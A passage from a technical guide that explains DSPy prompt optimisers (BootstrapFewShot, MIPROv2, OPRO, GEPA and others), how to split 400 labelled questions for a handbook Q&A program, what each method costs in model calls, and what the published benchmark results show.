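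He then ran GEPA with each score as its metric, repeated every configuration with ten random seeds, and graded all the resulting prompts on held-out examples with the score that detects the property. These are the averages for the larger of his two task models, Gemma-4-26B, with written feedback:

| Task | Property | Optimised with a score that detects it | Optimised with a score that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
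| Sorting facts by a stated number | Order | 0.984 | 0.513 |
| Sorting facts with distracting numbers | Order | 0.871 | 0.387 |
| Unscrambling five-sentence stories | Order | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Planning a trip | Order | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Extracting synthetic organisation charts* | References | 0.963 | 0.754 |
| Extracting relations from computer-science abstracts | References | 0.451 | 0.452 |
| Converting biomedical sentences to graphs | References | 0.468 | 0.442 |

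*The version with coded values and a small vocabulary.

The large gains are all on synthetic tasks. In trip planning, the model has to work out the order of the cities to satisfy the flight connections, so it gets the order right even if the metric ignores it. In the computer-science abstracts, the names of the entities usually identify them, so the reference-aware score adds little. Drchal concludes that detecting a property helps only if the model doesn't already get it right while solving the task and the optimiser can act on the information.

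Written feedback makes the scores harder to compare because its effect varied by task. On the organisation charts, the reference-aware score had almost no advantage without feedback (0.622 against 0.599). On the biomedical graphs, its advantage was larger without feedback (0.391 against 0.280) than with it, apparently because the comments mentioned wrong links even when the score ignored them. Feedback made no detectable difference on the ordering tasks, but it raised the result on the computer-science abstracts from 0.283 to 0.451.

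Drchal graded the results with the same score he had designed and was testing, which favours that score. Where a real dataset had its own standard metric, that metric showed an effect in the same direction. The study used one optimiser and has not been peer reviewed. The sorting results also depend on the seed prompts, which specified the output format but didn't mention sorting. If the metric also ignored order, the optimiser had no information showing that order mattered. A developer who wrote "sort these items" in the seed prompt would probably have seen a much smaller gap.

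For the handbook, this suggests adding a check when the program makes the kind of error the check detects. If nearly every quotation is already real, the quotation check will hardly affect which prompt scores highest, though it remains useful as a warning.

### Dividing the 400 questions

DSPy's guide to optimisation says that as few as 30 examples can be valuable, but recommends at least 300. For prompt optimisers, it suggests using 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation, and notes that this is often the opposite of the practice with neural networks.

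A neural network learns its weights from the training examples, and there may be millions of weights to set, so most of the data goes there. A prompt optimiser needs far fewer training examples, because a prompt has room for only a few demonstrations. By default, BootstrapFewShot collects at most four from the program's own runs. The harder job is choosing among many candidates whose scores are close together, and this depends on the validation set. For a pass-or-fail metric, the standard error of a score is

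$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true pass rate and $n$ is the number of examples. With a pass rate of 75%, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points on 60 questions and 2.8 on 240. Scoring every candidate on the same questions cancels part of this error, but 60 questions would still often be too few to separate two candidates that differ by three points. A larger validation set reduces the risk of picking a lucky candidate without removing it.

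GEPA's developers give the opposite advice. They recommend 80% for training and 20% for validation when there are more than 200 examples, and an even split when there are fewer. GEPA learns from failures on training examples, so a larger training set gives the proposer model more to learn from. It also runs each promising candidate on the whole validation set, so a larger validation set uses up the metric calls faster. A cap of 1,330 calls, roughly DSPy's "light" setting for a two-module program with 100 examples, allows 13 passes over 100 validation questions but only five over 240.

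Other practitioners divide their data differently. A recipe in Hugging Face's *Open-Source AI Cookbook* runs GEPA with 50% of the data for training, 5% for validation and 45% for testing. Decagon's *optimizing gepa for production*, a company blog post, reports that the ratio of training to validation data made little difference. Decagon also found that 20 to 100 examples worked better than 500, and that the prompts grew 75% longer with more data. It tested this on its own problem, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

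The handbook program uses MIPROv2, so the company follows DSPy's split. It first sets aside 100 questions as a test set, then divides the other 300 into 60 for training and 240 for validation:

```python
random.Random(0).shuffle(questions)
testset  = questions[:100]
trainset = questions[100:160]
valset   = questions[160:]

compiled = optimizer.compile(HandbookQA(), trainset=trainset, valset=valset)
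```

If the company later tries GEPA, it can swap the training and validation sets, using 240 questions for training and 60 for validation, and leave the test set unchanged. With 100 questions and a pass rate of 75%, the test score has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 15 points but not a gain of three.

A random shuffle is safe only if the questions are independent. If five employees asked about carrying over holiday, the shuffle will probably scatter their questions across the three sets, so the test set will contain near-copies of questions the optimiser has already used. The company should group near-duplicates before shuffling and assign each group to a single set. It should also calibrate the judge on answers to training questions, so that the test questions stay unused until the final comparison.

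## Searching over demonstrations and candidate instructions

Several optimisers need only a score from the metric. The score shows that one candidate beat another but not why, so these methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate.

### Collecting demonstrations with BootstrapFewShot

BootstrapFewShot makes demonstrations out of the program's own successful runs. With the default settings in DSPy's documentation, it works as follows:

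1. The optimiser copies the program to act as a teacher and puts up to 16 labelled training examples in the teacher's prompts. The developer can also supply a different teacher, such as the same program running on a stronger model.
2. It takes a training example, removes that example from the teacher's demonstrations, and runs the teacher on it.
3. It scores the output with the metric. If the output passes, it stores every module's inputs and outputs from the trace as a demonstration for that module.
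4. It repeats this until it has four stored demonstrations for each module or runs out of training examples.
5. It puts the stored demonstrations into a new copy of the program and fills the remaining places, up to 16 in total, with other labelled examples.

The handbook's labelled examples contain no search queries, so the query module depends on these traces for complete demonstrations. The metric still checks only the final output.

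Without the removal in step 2, the teacher's prompt could contain the question it is answering and the right answer. The teacher could then copy the answer and pass even if its search found nothing, and the optimiser would store a useless query as a demonstration.

Bootstrapping can't produce demonstrations for questions that the teacher never answers correctly, and it favours easy questions because they pass more often. Developers can let the teacher try each question several times with fresh random sampling. A question that the teacher answers correctly one time in five has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. DSPy's developers advise against more than two or three rounds unless the metric is very strict, because every round adds to the cost. The usual alternative is a stronger teacher. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues mostly used Llama-3-8B as its own teacher, but switched to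 GPT-4o for two harder tasks.

Errors in the metric also get into the demonstrations. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the handbook questions correctly, and the judge accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. About 6% of the passing traces then contain a wrong answer, and a set of four demonstrations drawn from them has a 23% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

### Comparing sets of demonstrations by random search

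BootstrapFewShot returns the first set of demonstrations it completes, which may not be a good one. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found large differences in score between sets for the same program. `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` therefore builds many sets and compares them:

1. The optimiser prepares three fixed candidates: the program without demonstrations, the program with labelled examples only, and the program with a set bootstrapped from the training examples in their original order.
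2. For each further candidate, it shuffles the training examples, picks a number of demonstrations at random and bootstraps a new set.
3. It scores every candidate on the validation set and returns the winner.

The default is 16 candidates. The handbook program makes two model calls per question, so scoring all 16 on the 240 validation questions takes 7,680 calls. The fixed candidates are a safeguard because they let the optimiser return the program without demonstrations if every set of demonstrations lowers the validation score.

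If the developer doesn't supply a validation set, DSPy scores the candidates on the training set, so some of the test questions may already appear in the prompt with their answers. With 16 demonstrations from 60 training questions, this could be true of more than a quarter of the questions, and the score would partly measure the model's ability to copy answers from the prompt.

### Writing and ranking instructions with APE

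APE searches for an instruction instead of a set of demonstrations. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), it starts from a set of examples and generates an instruction that works without any examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues describe the rest of the procedure:

1. A proposer model writes a batch of candidate instructions.
2. The optimiser scores each one and keeps those with the highest accuracy.
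3. The proposer model paraphrases each survivor.
4. The optimiser scores the paraphrases and keeps the best instruction.

Zhou and colleagues report that APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on 17 of 21 tasks selected from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. However, APE doesn't pass the ranking to the proposer model. It gives the model one good instruction at a time to paraphrase, with no information about what the good instructions have in common or which ones failed.

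### Showing the proposer model past scores with OPRO

OPRO gives the proposer model a record of earlier attempts. Yang and colleagues ran it on GSM8K in this way:

1. The optimiser scores a starting instruction on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260.
2. It writes a prompt for the proposer model containing the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and three random training examples. The prompt asks for a new instruction with a higher score.
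3. It sends this prompt eight times to get eight new instructions.
4. It scores them on the same sample and adds them to the record.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, by default for 200 rounds.

To test whether the record helps, Yang and colleagues also generated 50 instructions in a single round, with only the starting instruction as history. The best of the 50 was still the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. OPRO generated a similar number of instructions over about six rounds, and by then it had produced "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. Results were also worse when they hid the scores or listed the best instructions first. They suggest that the proposer model is influenced most by whatever comes last.

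The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, also mattered. At low temperatures the proposer model often repeated the same instruction for tens of rounds, and at high temperatures it tended to ignore the record.

Most of the improvement came early. OPRO uses about 2,100 scored answers per round, so it had used about 12,500 when it found "Let's do the math!". It found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." in round 107, after more than 220,000 scored answers, and that instruction scored only four points higher on the test set than the earlier one. A developer with a limited budget would have been wise to stop after ten rounds.

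OPRO depends on the proposer model's ability to find a pattern in a list of scores. Yang and colleagues tested this ability on numerical problems, including finding the shortest route through a set of points. With 10 points, all three models they tried found the shortest route every time. With 50 points, GPT-4's routes were 11% too long on average and text-bison's were 220% too long. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes such limits to errors in interpreting the problem's structure or in carrying out the solution method. Optimising prompts is a different problem, but *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which reran the method with Llama 2 models and Gemini-Pro, also reports limitations when small models act as the optimiser.

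Yang and colleagues tried replacing the proposer model's random examples with ones that earlier instructions had got wrong. The results were about the same, apparently because the model couldn't work out the cause of the errors from the wrong answers alone.

### COPRO and the credit-assignment problem

APE and OPRO tune one prompt. COPRO, DSPy's simplest instruction optimiser, extends the search to programs with several modules. DSPy's *Optimizers* describes three steps:

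1. A proposer model writes ten candidate instructions for each module.
2. The optimiser scores them on the training set and keeps the best.
3. It repeats the process from the winners, for three rounds in all.

The guide estimates the compute COPRO needs by multiplying the number of candidates per round by the number of rounds and the number of modules. For the handbook program, this gives 60, which is the number of instructions to score. The optimiser must run the program on the training set to score each one, so with 60 training questions and two calls per question, COPRO needs about 7,200 calls.

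Tuning a program one module at a time can also miss improvements that depend on two modules together. In this invented example, a new query instruction finds the handbook's tables of leave entitlements, and a new answer instruction explains how to read them:

| | Old answer instruction | New answer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old query instruction | 62% | 61% |
| New query instruction | 61% | 74% |

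Either change alone lowers the score slightly, so a search that changes one module at a time rejects both. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built a module-by-module version of OPRO but dropped it after early tests because its results didn't justify its cost.

Another approach is to change all the modules at once and record the program's overall score beside each module's instruction. This takes less compute, but it creates a credit-assignment problem because every module receives the same score. A good query instruction paired with a bad answer instruction gets a low score, which makes the proposer model less likely to suggest similar instructions.

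### How MIPRO and MIPROv2 choose combinations

MIPRO separates writing the options from deciding which of them deserve credit. MIPROv2, the version in DSPy, follows these steps, according to DSPy's *MIPROv2 Optimizer*:

1. It bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module from the training set.
2. A proposer model writes several instructions for each module. Its prompt includes a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations, and a random tip such as "be concise".
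3. The optimiser picks an instruction and a set of demonstrations for every module and scores this combination on a small batch of validation examples.
4. It updates a statistical model of which choices go with high scores, then uses that model to pick the next combination.
5. At regular intervals, it takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set.
6. It returns the combination with the highest full score.

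The original MIPRO used the training set for scoring as well.

#### Writing instructions from the data and the program

The proposer model summarises the data by going through the training examples in batches and noting patterns until it has replied five times that it has nothing to add. It then condenses its notes into two or three sentences, which nobody checks. In Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' experiments, the summary for a task about classifying iris flowers ended with "Is this correct? Can I improve this?"

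Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran OPRO on three programs with and without the summaries and demonstrations, which they call grounding. Grounding made a large difference on some tasks. It raised the score on HotPotQA from 36.0%, which was no better than the unoptimised program, to 39.0%. On a task of finding evidence for claims, it raised the score from 25.7% to 32.5%, but on a set of logic puzzles it lowered the score from 76.1% to 73.5%.

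The proposer model sometimes wrote an instruction about a particular example instead of the task. For the logic puzzles, the best instruction from one run describes a detective and a suspect who wears gloves. It still raised the training score from 57.0% to 65.4%. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that such instructions may work because they act as demonstrations.

#### The surrogate model

The statistical model in step 4 is called a surrogate model because it stands in for running the program. It predicts a combination's score from the scores of combinations the optimiser has already tried. With seven instructions and seven sets of demonstrations for each of the handbook program's two modules, there are $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations, and the company can afford to try only a few dozen. Using such a model to choose what to try next is called Bayesian optimisation.

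MIPRO's surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It splits the past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest. It then estimates how likely a combination $c$ is to occur in the high-scoring group, $\ell(c)$, and in the rest, $g(c)$, and favours combinations for which the ratio

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

is large. Suppose that after 20 trials, the third query instruction appears in four of the best five and in three of the other 15. Looking at that choice alone, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so the optimiser will try the instruction more often. The real estimator smooths these frequencies so that an untried option still has a chance.

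MIPRO uses a version that estimates the choices jointly. If it tries the new query instruction and the new answer instruction together, it can detect that they work well as a pair. But it cannot improve the options, so if all seven query instructions are poor, further trials will only identify the best of them.

### What MIPRO gained

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks in 2024, with Llama-3-8B as the task model and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the proposer model. Most tasks had 500 training examples. They ran each method five times and averaged the scores on a test set. The middle columns of this table give the best result from any method that tuned only instructions or only demonstrations:

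| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe: logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | **79.4** |
| HotPotQA: questions needing two articles | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | **46.4** |
| HoVer: finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | **39.0** |
| HotPotQA with formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | **23.3** |
| Iris: classifying flowers | 40.9 | 36.4 | **94.1** | 88.6 |
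| Iris with a misspelt species name | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | **68.7** |
| Heart disease: diagnosis from patient data | 26.8 | 25.8 | **79.2** | 74.2 |

MIPRO has the highest average on five tasks, but its lead on HotPotQA is not statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of 13 points is over tuning demonstrations alone, on a version of HotPotQA with formatting rules. MIPRO beats its own instruction-only version by about nine points on that task.

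#### When demonstrations mattered more

On HotPotQA, demonstrations alone added ten points and instructions alone added three. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that models can already answer a question from a passage, so a better description of that task doesn't help much.

The largest gains from demonstrations are on Iris and heart disease. The heart-disease task has only two possible answers, so the unoptimised program's 26.8% is well below what guessing would give. It was probably failing for some reason other than poor diagnosis, such as giving answers in a form the metric rejected. Demonstrations would fix this quickly, which makes the 52-point gain less impressive than it looks.

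#### When instructions mattered more

In the version of HotPotQA with formatting rules, the required format depends on the kind of answer. A person's name must be in lower case, a place must have no punctuation, a date must end with "Peace!", and anything else must be in capitals. A few demonstrations may not cover all four cases, and they don't include the rule that connects the cases. Optimising the instructions alone worked better on this task than optimising the demonstrations, and MIPRO beat both by a wide margin.

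The seed prompt for this task already stated the rules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues say their optimisers have limited ability to infer such rules without a handwritten seed prompt. For the handbook program, the company should therefore put its 60-word limit in the docstring instead of relying on the optimiser to infer it.

The misspelling in the Iris task was originally an accident. The prompt called one species "versicolour", but the reference answers used "versicolor". If a teacher always copies the misspelling, its answers for that species are always marked wrong, so bootstrapping cannot produce a demonstration of it. MIPRO did best on this task, but the result is hard to interpret. Instruction tuning alone scored 20 points higher with the misspelling than without it, which suggests that scores on the test set of only 75 flowers vary a lot by chance.

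#### How much the surrogate model helped

MIPRO outscored plain random search by 4.0 points on ScoNe, 0.6 on HotPotQA and 1.8 on HoVer. Random search tunes only demonstrations, so these differences could come from tuning instructions as well, from the surrogate model or from both.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also compared the surrogate with random search for choosing demonstrations alone. The surrogate gained 2.0 points on ScoNe and 0.4 on each of the other two tasks, but only the ScoNe gain was significant. For instructions alone, the surrogate did worse than grounded OPRO on ScoNe and HotPotQA and slightly better on HoVer. The experiments support tuning instructions and demonstrations together, especially for tasks with explicit rules, but provide much weaker evidence that Bayesian optimisation finds better combinations than simpler searches do.

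The results also come from one small task model that is more than two years old. GEPA's developers have since reported better results than MIPROv2's with a method that uses written feedback as well as scores.

### Counting the cost for the handbook program

Suppose the company wants to compare 30 candidates on its 240 validation questions. The program makes two model calls per question, so scoring every candidate in full takes

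$$30 \times 240 \times 2 = 14{,}400$$

calls to the task model. The handbook metric also calls an LLM judge once per question, which adds another 7,200.

MIPROv2 can instead score each of the 30 on a batch of 25 questions and run a full scoring after every ten trials:

| | Program runs | Task-model calls | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 candidates on all 240 questions | 7,200 | 14,400 | 7,200 |
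| 30 candidates on batches of 25 | 750 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Three full scorings | 720 | 1,440 | 720 |
| Total with small batches | 1,470 | 2,940 | 1,470 |

Small batches reduce the number of calls by about 80%, not counting those for bootstrapping and writing instructions, which both approaches need.

The disadvantage is that scores on small batches are noisy. If the program passes 75% of the time, a score on 25 questions has a standard error of 8.7 points, compared with 2.8 points on 240, so a single batch is weak evidence about a candidate. The surrogate model compensates by combining results across trials. With seven options for each choice, each option appears in about four of the 30 trials on average, or about 100 program runs. Still, at most three combinations receive a full evaluation, and the final choice is one of them.

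Thirty trials is also few compared with the published experiments. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used about 300 small-batch trials on HotPotQA and ScoNe, and they didn't test very small budgets. The company shouldn't assume that a run one-tenth as long will give the same gains.

The settings need some care as well. The handbook code uses `auto="light"`, which, according to DSPy's MIPROv2 page, limits the validation set to 100 examples. More than half of the company's 240 validation questions would go unused. The page carries a warning that it is outdated, so the safest course is to set the values directly:

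```python
optimizer = dspy.MIPROv2(
    metric=handbook_metric, auto=None, num_candidates=7)

compiled = optimizer.compile(
    HandbookQA(), trainset=trainset, valset=valset,
    num_trials=30, minibatch_size=25,
    minibatch_full_eval_steps=10)
```

The number of candidates, seven, follows a rule of thumb from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues that each choice should have fewer options than the number of trials divided by the number of choices. The handbook program has four choices, because each of its two modules needs an instruction and a set of demonstrations. With 30 trials, the limit is $30/4 = 7.5$ options per choice.

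### Matching the method to the data and budget

This table compares the methods for the handbook program, leaving out judge calls and, for the last three, the calls for bootstrapping and writing instructions:

| Method | When to use it | Task-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| LabeledFewShot | As a first baseline, with any number of labelled examples | 0 |
| BootstrapFewShot | With about ten examples and a small budget | At most 120 |
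| COPRO | When the demonstrations are good but the instructions aren't | About 7,200 |
| BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch | With 50 or more examples, when different sets of demonstrations give different scores | 7,680 |
| MIPROv2 with small batches | With 200 or more examples, when both instructions and demonstrations need work | 2,940 |

LabeledFewShot puts random labelled examples in the prompt, so it needs no model calls to compile. If it reaches the company's target, the company doesn't need a search that uses more calls. BootstrapFewShot needs at most one pass over the 60 training questions, and usually much less because it stops after finding four demonstrations. Random search uses more calls than MIPROv2 here only because it scores every candidate on the whole validation set. The company could reduce the number of calls by trying eight candidates instead of 16.

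The threshold of 50 examples for random search is a judgement based on how noisy comparisons between candidates become with fewer. DSPy's developers recommend a validation set of 50 to 500 examples for MIPROv2, but their guide to optimisers sets no minimum for any method. They also warn that tuned demonstrations tend to overfit more than tuned instructions, which is a reason to prefer tuning instructions when examples are few or unrepresentative.

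The KNNFewShot optimiser finds the training examples most similar to each new question and uses them as demonstrations. This helps when questions vary so much that no single set of demonstrations suits them all, but the program has to bootstrap again for every question. Another optimiser, InferRules, uses a model to turn bootstrapped demonstrations into written rules, which a developer can read and edit before using the program.

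The bill depends on the number of calls, the model and the length of the prompts. DSPy's optimiser guide says that one run of MIPROv2 or GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars, while DSPy elsewhere quotes two dollars for a simple run. Demonstrations also make every later call longer, so a prompt with 16 of them costs more each time the program uses it. With 400 labelled questions, the company has enough data for MIPROv2, but it should run LabeledFewShot and BootstrapFewShot first, because they cost almost nothing and give it a baseline for judging MIPROv2.

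## Rewriting prompts from written feedback

MIPROv2 can detect that a query instruction scores badly, but not that the searches fail because the handbook lists holidays under "annual leave". A person would soon notice this by reading a few failed searches. ProTeGi, TextGrad, GEPA and SIMBA have a language model read what the program did on particular examples and rewrite the prompt accordingly.

### Criticism in place of a gradient

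ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) use written criticism the way neural network training uses a gradient. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), ProTeGi draws its criticisms from a small batch of examples, and TextGrad passes criticism back through programs with several steps. A model then edits the prompt to address the criticism. ProTeGi keeps the best few prompts from each round, whereas TextGrad always revises the current best one.

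The analogy holds in two respects. A criticism, unlike a score, can indicate how to change a prompt. A model can also pass the criticism backwards through a program. Suppose the handbook program answers a question about a sick child with the rules for an employee's own illness. A model can reason that the answer was wrong because it relied on the wrong passages, which were chosen because the query didn't mention dependants. The query instruction should therefore ask for the person concerned. This partly addresses the credit-assignment problem, because each module gets its own correction from one final error, as each layer of a neural network does.

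The analogy fails because there is no derivative. After a small gradient step of size $\eta$ from the weights $\theta$, the error $L$ becomes

$$L\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)\big) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

so if $L$ is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step must reduce the error on the examples used. Nothing similar holds for a criticism. It is a model's opinion about a cause, and the opinion may be wrong. If the edit does harm, the optimiser can't take the same step at a tenth of the size. Gradients from different examples can be averaged, but "give more detail" and "be briefer" have no average. Every rewrite is a guess, and the optimiser has to run the program to find out whether it helped.

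### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, treats the rewriting as evolution. It keeps a pool of candidates, which at the start contains only the seed program and its score on each validation example. Agrawal and colleagues then repeat these steps until the rollouts run out:

1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool, using the Pareto rule described below.
2. It picks one module to revise. The modules take turns.
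3. It runs the parent on a small random batch of training examples, three by default, and collects the traces, scores and written feedback.
4. The proposer model reads the module's instruction, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new instruction.
5. GEPA runs the resulting child on the same batch and discards it if its average score is no higher than the parent's.
6. If the child did better, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

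At the end it returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The feedback can be very simple. For HotPotQA, Agrawal and colleagues listed the documents the program still had to find at each stage. For a task with strict output rules, they listed the rules the response had followed and those it had broken. Many metrics already produce such text but discard it. When generated code fails to compile, for example, the compiler produces an error message, but the metric returns only a zero.

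GEPA also asks the proposer model to find "all niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and feedback and copy it into the new instruction, because the task model may not have it later. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) shows how much can depend on this request. Its task was to sort bank customers' messages into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback on errors. A simpler optimiser initially scored 0.372 and GEPA scored 0.664. In the search logs, the simpler optimiser made early edits that changed only the formatting and scored zero, while GEPA's request told the proposer model to copy the facts needed for the task.

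#### One round on the handbook

Suppose it is the query module's turn (the numbers here are invented). On three training questions the parent scores 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. The two lower scores are for wrong answers with real quotations. The feedback shows that both searches missed the right passage and lists the chapters where it appears. The proposer model adds a rule to search for the type of leave instead of the employee's reason for wanting it. The child scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. Its average of 0.8 beats the parent's 0.6, so it advances to the validation set.

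Three questions are too few to test an edit reliably. Suppose the metric is pass-or-fail and the parent and child prompts each have an independent 75% chance of passing each question. The child would still beat its parent 31% of the time, and a child with an 85% chance would win only 41% of the time. In practice the results are less independent, since parent and child answer the same questions, but GEPA will still admit some useless edits and reject some good ones. The batch mainly saves money by filtering out many bad edits before they are run on the validation set.

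With the company's 60 validation questions, a rejected child costs six program runs and an accepted one costs 66. The company could set the total directly:

```python
optimizer = dspy.GEPA(
    metric=handbook_metric_with_feedback,
    reflection_lm=strong_model,
    max_metric_calls=2000)

compiled = optimizer.compile(
    HandbookQA(), trainset=questions[160:], valset=questions[100:160])
```

If GEPA accepts a third of its rewrites, 2,000 runs allow about 75 rewrites and 25 new candidates, with more than three quarters of the runs used for validation. Agrawal and colleagues also used most of their runs for validation. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs that supplied feedback to reach its best prompt, depending on the task.

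The `reflection_lm` setting names the proposer model. DSPy recommends a strong one.

### Choosing parents with the Pareto rule

The obvious choice of parent is the candidate with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this could trap the search: GEPA made one good change, then spent the rest of its rollouts failing to improve on the result. Their alternative is to keep every candidate that has the best score on at least one validation example. In this invented case, GEPA has three candidates and four validation questions:

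| | Holiday | Sick child | Travel costs | Notice period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | **1.0** | **1.0** | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.775 |
| Candidate B | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.4 | 0.550 |
| Candidate C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.725 |

A leads on three questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. It never picks C, although C's average is far higher than B's. An optimiser that kept the two candidates with the best averages would keep A and C and discard B, the only candidate that can answer the question about travel costs.

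GEPA's rule is narrower than the usual definition of a Pareto front, which includes every candidate that isn't dominated. A candidate is dominated if another is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. C belongs on the usual front because it beats A on travel costs and B on everything else, but GEPA leaves it out because it doesn't have the top score on any example. Candidates often tie for the top score when the metric is pass-or-fail. GEPA counts them all as leaders, then removes any that another leader dominates.

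A candidate can also come first on a question by luck, particularly if the model's answers vary from run to run. B, for example, might have found the travel rules only by chance and might not find them again. GEPA reduces the effect of lucky wins by choosing parents in proportion to the number of questions they lead on, and it still uses the average score to pick the final prompt.

### Merging two candidates

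Because GEPA revises one module at a time, one line of descent may improve the query instruction while another improves the answer instruction. The merge step combines these improvements without calling the proposer model. It looks for two candidates that share an ancestor, neither descended from the other. Both must score at least as well as the ancestor, and at least one module must have been changed in only one of them.

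For each module, the merged program takes the version that differs from the ancestor's. If both candidates changed the same module differently, it takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Suitable pairs are rare, and by default DSPy allows at most five merges in a run.

Merging wouldn't have found the pair of handbook instructions that together raised the score from 62% to 74%. Each instruction alone lowered the score to 61%, so each parent would have scored below the ancestor. The Pareto rule might have found the pair, because if the new query instruction scored highest on even one question about leave entitlements, it could remain a candidate long enough for GEPA to revise the answer instruction too.

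The effect of merging depended on the model. On GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4%. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9% to 52.4%, and on one task the merged program scored more than eight points below the seed prompt. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges, as they had used the same settings for both models. DSPy turns merging on by default, so a developer with a small model should try a run without it.

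### SIMBA

SIMBA, another DSPy optimiser, produces demonstrations as well as instructions, whereas GEPA writes only instructions. According to *PromptOps* (2026), which concerns prompts for LLM judges, SIMBA derives candidate rules and demonstrations from traces of earlier runs, and updates its set of candidates by repeatedly scoring them on small batches. For the handbook, it might turn a failed search into a rule about which words to use, or keep a successful search as an example to imitate. Demonstrations can convey a pattern that is hard to put into words, but SIMBA's carry the same risks as bootstrapped ones.

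### GEPA's results

The figures here come from the February 2026 revision of the GEPA paper. Agrawal and colleagues used six tasks:

- HotPotQA and HoVer, where the program has to search several times.
- IFBench, which tests obedience to precise rules such as "answer only with yes or no". Its test rules don't appear in the training data.
- PUPA, where the program rewrites private requests so that an outside model can help without seeing personal information.
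- AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, each attempted five times.
- LiveBench-Math, another set of maths problems.

They set the rollouts for each task by running MIPROv2 on its "heavy" setting and giving GEPA about the same number, 3,936 on average. GRPO, the method that changes weights, had 24,000 per task. These are the test scores on Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
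|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | **62.3** |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | **38.6** |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | **52.3** |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | **91.9** |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | **38.0** | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | **52.0** |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | **54.9** |

#### Against GRPO

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is six percentage points, the same figure as in the abstract that Agrawal and colleagues published at the ICLR 2026 conference. The paper's first version, from July 2025, gave 10% because it covered only the first four tasks in the table.

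More than 90% of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotPotQA and HoVer. On both tasks, GEPA received a list of the documents its searches had missed, while GRPO received only a score. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of information as well as two ways of changing a program. GRPO might have done better with a separate reward for each search.

The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But on that task GEPA gained less than two points over the seed prompt, or about five questions out of 294, and GRPO lost a point. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts were also few for reinforcement learning, where recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. Most GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights on HoVer left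 a similar gap.

#### Against other prompt optimisers

On GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues also tested TextGrad, with the same number of rollouts and nearly the same feedback:

| Task | Seed prompt | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | **69.0** |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | **52.7** |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | **51.7** |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | **94.5** |
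| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | **59.3** |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | **64.1** |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | **65.2** |

TextGrad uses written feedback but did barely better than MIPROv2, which doesn't. Written feedback alone therefore doesn't explain GEPA's lead, which must also depend on how the optimiser uses that feedback.

The ICLR abstract reports that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 percentage points, but the averages in the tables differ by 6.6 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 7.0 on Qwen3 8B. The claim is correct only if the 10 is read as a relative improvement. The abstract's example is a 12-point lead on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 scored seven points below the seed prompt.

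GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include demonstrations. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by tuning on GPT-4.1 mini directly.

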